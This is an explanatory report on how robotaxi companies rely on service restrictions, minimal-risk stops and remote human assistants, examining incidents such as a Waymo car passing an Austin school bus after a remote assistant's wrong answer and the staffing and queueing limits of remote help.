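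A history of minor incidents may not help predict the next serious one. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, none of which involved hitting a pedestrian. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car, and in two a passer-by vandalised it. In one of the remaining two, the Uber car struck a bent post, and in the other the operator swerved into a parked car to avoid oncoming traffic.

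## How operators rely on human help and restricted service

Robotaxi companies know more than anyone else about what their cars can't do, but they publish little of it. Their precautions are easier to observe, and each is evidence of where the company thinks its software's limits are. A company that doubts its software in some situation can keep its cars out of that situation, make them stop, or have them signal for human help.

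### Restricting where and when cars run

In California, a driverless car may carry passengers only within the operational design domain approved by the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). In November 2025 the DMV extended Waymo's domain to more of the state, including San Diego and Sacramento (Waymo, 2026). Within its domain, a company can stop driving on certain roads, in certain places or at certain times, as Waymo did with flood-prone roads.

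Officials can also impose limits. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules that let local emergency officials order cars out of an area electronically. The rules also let the DMV restrict the size of a company's fleet and where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive, according to CDLLife. San Francisco's city government now keeps robotaxis away from large events. The mayor's office believes the cars work well in normal conditions but fail in unusual ones, according to the Ukrainian site GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which summarises a Fast Company investigation.

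After its cars entered closed construction zones in Phoenix in April 2026, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures (NHTSA, 2026). On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo then paused freeway trips in several cities, a day after it had suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather (SFist, 2026).

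Freeway trips later resumed, and on 5 November three cars entered another construction zone. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company stopped selling freeway trips in all its markets. *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026), in the Bulgarian newspaper Сега, reports that the company continued testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. California's ban didn't apply in Arizona, Texas or Florida, so Waymo chose to pause trips there. That choice is better evidence that the company doubted its software than the pause in California, although Waymo may also have wanted to avoid further bans.

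Restrictions are an imprecise way to avoid unusual situations. A company can plan around a forecast storm, but it can't predict when a patrol car will start weaving across the lanes to hold back traffic. To be sure of avoiding that, it would have to keep its cars off freeways entirely, even though the great majority of freeway trips would have gone well.

### Stopping

A car that meets trouble mid-trip can seek a minimal risk condition. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their vehicles do this and how they use remote staff. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, requires a truck to stay safe even if nobody answers its request for help, for example by pulling off the freeway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). The robotaxi company Motional wrote to Markey that if a car loses its connection during a request, it moves to a safe position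 or stays in one, and comes to a controlled stop. If remote staff can't resolve the problem, the car stays there and Motional may send somebody out.

All this works only if the car can find a safe place to stop. In November 2026 a Waymo car stopped on the tracks at a railway station in San Diego just as the crossing gates came down. Its two passengers got out. The empty car then reversed through a gate, breaking the gate and its rear window, according to the Bosnian site Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu*. The transit operator is investigating why the car stopped there. The car may not have been trying to reach a minimal risk condition, but a car that stops whenever it can't interpret a situation must be able to recognize railway crossings and avoid stopping on them.

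Stopping in the road is sometimes right. After the Santa Monica collision in January 2026, the Waymo car stopped in its lane almost immediately, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). A remote assistant called emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. Koopman had recommended roughly this sequence after the Cruise car dragged a pedestrian while pulling over.

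A stopped car can still put other people at risk. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or longer nearly 1,600 times, and people had to remove about 60 of the cars by hand. GSMinfo reports that one car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and another delayed a fire crew for several minutes on its way to the burning substation.

A stopped car can also be hard to get moving again. Autoblog (2021) describes a Waymo van that requested remote help in a long work zone. It reversed a few feet, blocked the lane completely and stayed there even after the cones were gone. It then drove off, stopped a few blocks later, and moved again just as a Waymo employee arrived to help. When it stopped once more, the employee got in and drove the passenger the rest of the way.

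### Asking a remote assistant

Companies use remote assistance to avoid such rescues. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) and letter to Markey describe how a request works, using an odd arrangement of traffic cones as an example.

1. The car approaches a construction site and the software can't tell which lane the cones are meant to close.
2. The software sends a question about the lane to Waymo's staff. It keeps control of the car and goes on trying to work out the answer. Waymo says that the software resolves the vast majority of its questions before a human replies.
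3. The question goes to a free assistant with a certificate for that type of request.
4. The assistant watches live video from the car's outside cameras, alongside a three-dimensional picture of what the software has detected. The assistant can also rewind the video.
5. The assistant answers. Depending on the problem, this may mean marking a lane as closed, asking the car to use a particular lane or drawing a path for it.
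6. The software checks the advice against what the sensors detect now, and then follows it, delays or refuses. In one of Waymo's examples, the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter the suggested path.
7. If the car still can't proceed, Waymo sends someone to drive it away.

The assistant then returns to the pool and may next help a car in another city. Waymo says the average time from question to answer is "a matter of seconds" but does not give a figure.

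### Staffing and response times

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any moment for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). About half work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. Human Progress (2026) reports that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since relaxed the rule.

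Waymo had 70 assistants on duty at once, so it must employ several times that many in total. Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare For Waymo's Fleet* mistakenly gives 70 as the total. By September, Waymo had more than 3,800 vehicles, which is at least 54 per assistant if the number on duty hasn't changed.

Human Progress argues that the staffing figure proves the cars handle most situations alone. It does rule out the idea that humans are secretly driving them:

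- assistants' time = 70 × 168 hours = 11,760 hours a week
- driving time = 4 million miles a week ÷ 25 mph = 160,000 hours a week

Even if the assistants never rested, they could attend to the cars for only about 7 percent of the cars' driving time. But if each request took 30 seconds, they could answer 1.4 million a week, or one every three miles. The true number of requests is presumably much lower, because companies need spare staff for busy periods. The staffing figure alone doesn't show whether a car needs help every ten miles or every thousand.

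All seven companies declined to say how often their cars request human help, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo calls the rate a trade secret and says only that requests per mile have fallen materially. It also argues that a raw count would mislead, because its cars send requests even when they could confidently proceed. That objection is fair, but Waymo could address it by publishing how often a human's answer changed what the car did, a figure Markey also requested and Waymo declined to provide.

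In 2022, about 90 percent of Motional's remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6 percent now. The company attributes the drop to better software. These interactions may have nearly disappeared, or their share may have fallen partly because other types increased. Motional doesn't give the totals needed to tell.

The table combines the companies' letters with answers they later gave Markey's office. The delay is the time a signal takes to travel one way between the car and the assistant.

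| Company | Location of assistants | One-way delay | Can assistants move the vehicle directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad | only by prompting a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph, never used outside training |
| Tesla | Texas, California | not given | yes, at up to 10 mph as a last resort |
| Zoox | United States | up to 333 ms | no |
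| May Mobility | Michigan | 100 to 140 ms, at worst 500 ms | no |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | no |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | no |
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | not given | no |

Markey's office treats these delays as a serious risk and cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The concern is reasonable for Tesla, whose staff can steer the car, but it matters less for companies whose staff only answer questions. At 30 mph, a car travels 1.3 m in the extra tenth of a second that a signal takes to reach the Philippines, but 67 m in the five seconds an assistant might need to think.

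The office's objection to assistants without American driving licences has more merit. Waymo requires its overseas staff to hold a Philippine licence and trains them in local American road rules, but they may have little experience of American roads. The company leaves complex emergencies to a team in the United States.

### The school bus in Austin

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the clearest public example of a remote assistant's mistake, which happened in the United States.

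At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up pupils on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road in Austin with two through lanes each way. Its red lights were flashing and both of its stop arms were out. It was daylight, with clear weather and a dry road. An empty Waymo car coming from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars overtook the bus on its own side of the road.

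The Waymo car's software sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, another car passed on the Waymo car's side. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. Nobody was hurt.

The Waymo car had correctly stopped, and would probably have stayed stopped if it had not received the wrong answer. Five human drivers broke the same law within moments, so the car did no worse than the traffic around it.

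Markey's office asks whether the assistant had an American licence and whether a slow connection delayed the video. The assistant's location rules out the link to the Philippines. A delay of a fraction of a second also seems unlikely to explain the wrong answer, since the arms were still out when the car drove off. The NTSB has not yet said what the assistant could see or why the answer was wrong. It is also examining another Waymo car that passed an Austin school bus on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026).

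### Does the assistant only advise?

Operators insist that remote assistants only give advice and the automated system does the driving. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told a Senate hearing that an assistant's guidance is "just one additional input", according to The Blaze. The companies say their systems refuse unsafe advice, and that preventing a collision never depends on an assistant reacting in time.

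This accurately describes some requests. If an assistant draws a path through a parked van, the sensors detect the van and the software can reject the path. But in Austin, the software requested help because it couldn't determine whether the signals were active, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. Koopman makes the same point about a car that needs a person to confirm whether a traffic light is red. He regards today's robotaxi as a hybrid of computer and human driver, in which the assistants have safety duties whatever their job title.

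The two views are partly compatible. The software can have sole control of the steering and brakes while a remote assistant makes the decision that determines whether the car breaks the law. A safety case for the car therefore has to include the remote assistant's error rate. Waymo and May Mobility declined to describe incidents in which remote assistance played a part, while Motional says it has had no such crash or near miss.

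### Koopman's four conditions

Koopman argues that a service relying on remote assistants has four requirements. The car must ask for help when it needs it, the assistant must understand the scene, the assistant must have enough time and control to resolve the problem, and something must limit the harm when the assistant is wrong.

Self-driving cars don't always ask for help at the right time. The Austin car did, but the cars that failed to recognise freeway closures had no reason to ask about them. Koopman notes that machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations, which is where a car needs help. Cars can also ask too readily, as many did at San Francisco's dark traffic signals. Making a car more willing to ask reduces the number of times it fails to ask when it needs help, but increases the number of unnecessary requests.

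Assistants have good tools for understanding a scene. For example, they can rewind the video, which can show whether a person lying in the road fell or was hit. But they may not have enough time to use these tools. Koopman thinks understanding a complex scene can take tens of seconds or more, while Waymo says its interactions typically last only seconds and measures its assistants partly on handling time. Most requests are probably simple enough to answer quickly, but in Austin an assistant misjudged a bus with flashing lights in clear daylight.

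Remote staff have time to help when the car is stopped and nothing is approaching. On a freeway at 65 mph, a car travels about 290 m in ten seconds, so it has to handle the danger itself. The Cruise car began dragging the pedestrian before remote staff had connected. Most remote assistants also can't move a car that doesn't act on any of their suggestions. Tesla's staff can, which may clear a blocked road sooner but makes connection quality and protection against hackers more important.

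Companies deal with human error mainly by trying to prevent it. Waymo tests assistants on each type of request, retrains them every six months and withdraws their certificates immediately after a mistake. An outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, confirmed in 2025 that the programme followed industry best practice. These measures did not prevent the Austin error, and nothing stopped it from affecting how the car drove.

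Asking a second assistant might have helped. If one assistant in 1,000 wrongly answers "no" to a question about a school bus, two assistants would both be wrong once in a million times, provided their mistakes were independent. But they would be watching the same video and might make the same mistake. A simpler safeguard would be to make the car wait until its own sensors also indicate that the bus's signals are off. The car would occasionally wait behind a bus needlessly, but that is a small drawback compared with the risk to a child.

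### Bainbridge's irony

Some of this difficulty is much older than robotaxis. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined industrial plants where computers had taken over most of the operators' work. She observed that designers often automate because they consider people unreliable, yet they leave people the tasks they can't work out how to automate. Once the easy work is automated, operators are left with the hardest tasks, often with less practice and less knowledge of what the machine has been doing. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because operators rarely have to step in.

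Remote assistance fits this pattern fairly well. The software handles clear roads and sends ambiguous scenes to a human assistant, who has to judge them without having seen what led up to them. As the software improves, the easy requests should disappear first. Assistants may then spend less time per mile but a larger share of it on difficult scenes, so a falling request rate doesn't necessarily make remote assistance safer.

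An assistant who serves thousands of cars gets far more practice than an operator waiting for one machine to fail. Assistants also don't have to keep watching an uneventful road, as Uber's operator in Tempe was supposed to do but didn't. But some of their work is easy, such as checking whether a passenger has left the car dirty, and if most questions resolve themselves before anyone answers, assistants might come to assume that their answers rarely matter.

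### When requests arrive together

A shared pool of assistants is efficient because cars normally need help at different times. Suppose 1,000 cars are on the road, each needs help once an hour, and each request takes an assistant 30 seconds. On average, about 8 assistants are busy (1,000 × 30 ÷ 3,600). If the requests are independent, that number typically varies by about √8, or roughly 3, so a staff of 20 would almost always be enough.

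A power cut makes many cars request help at once, as happened in San Francisco. If 200 of these cars each send one extra request in the same minute, requests over the hour rise by only 20 percent, but with 20 assistants the last car waits about five minutes. A car waiting in a junction may block other robotaxis, which then send requests too.

A larger staff shortens the queue, but Waymo sends each request only to assistants with the right certificate. Staff who cover several cities can help during a local power cut, but they are less useful when a storm affects many cities or a software update increases requests from the whole fleet. Koopman urges companies to plan for hurricanes and earthquakes before they experience one.

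Zoox's letter to Markey describes a more direct safeguard. The company monitors how busy its assistants are and can bring in more of them, move requests to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available. Taking cars out of service early enough would keep the queue of requests short, but it would also shrink the service during emergencies, when some people may need a ride most.
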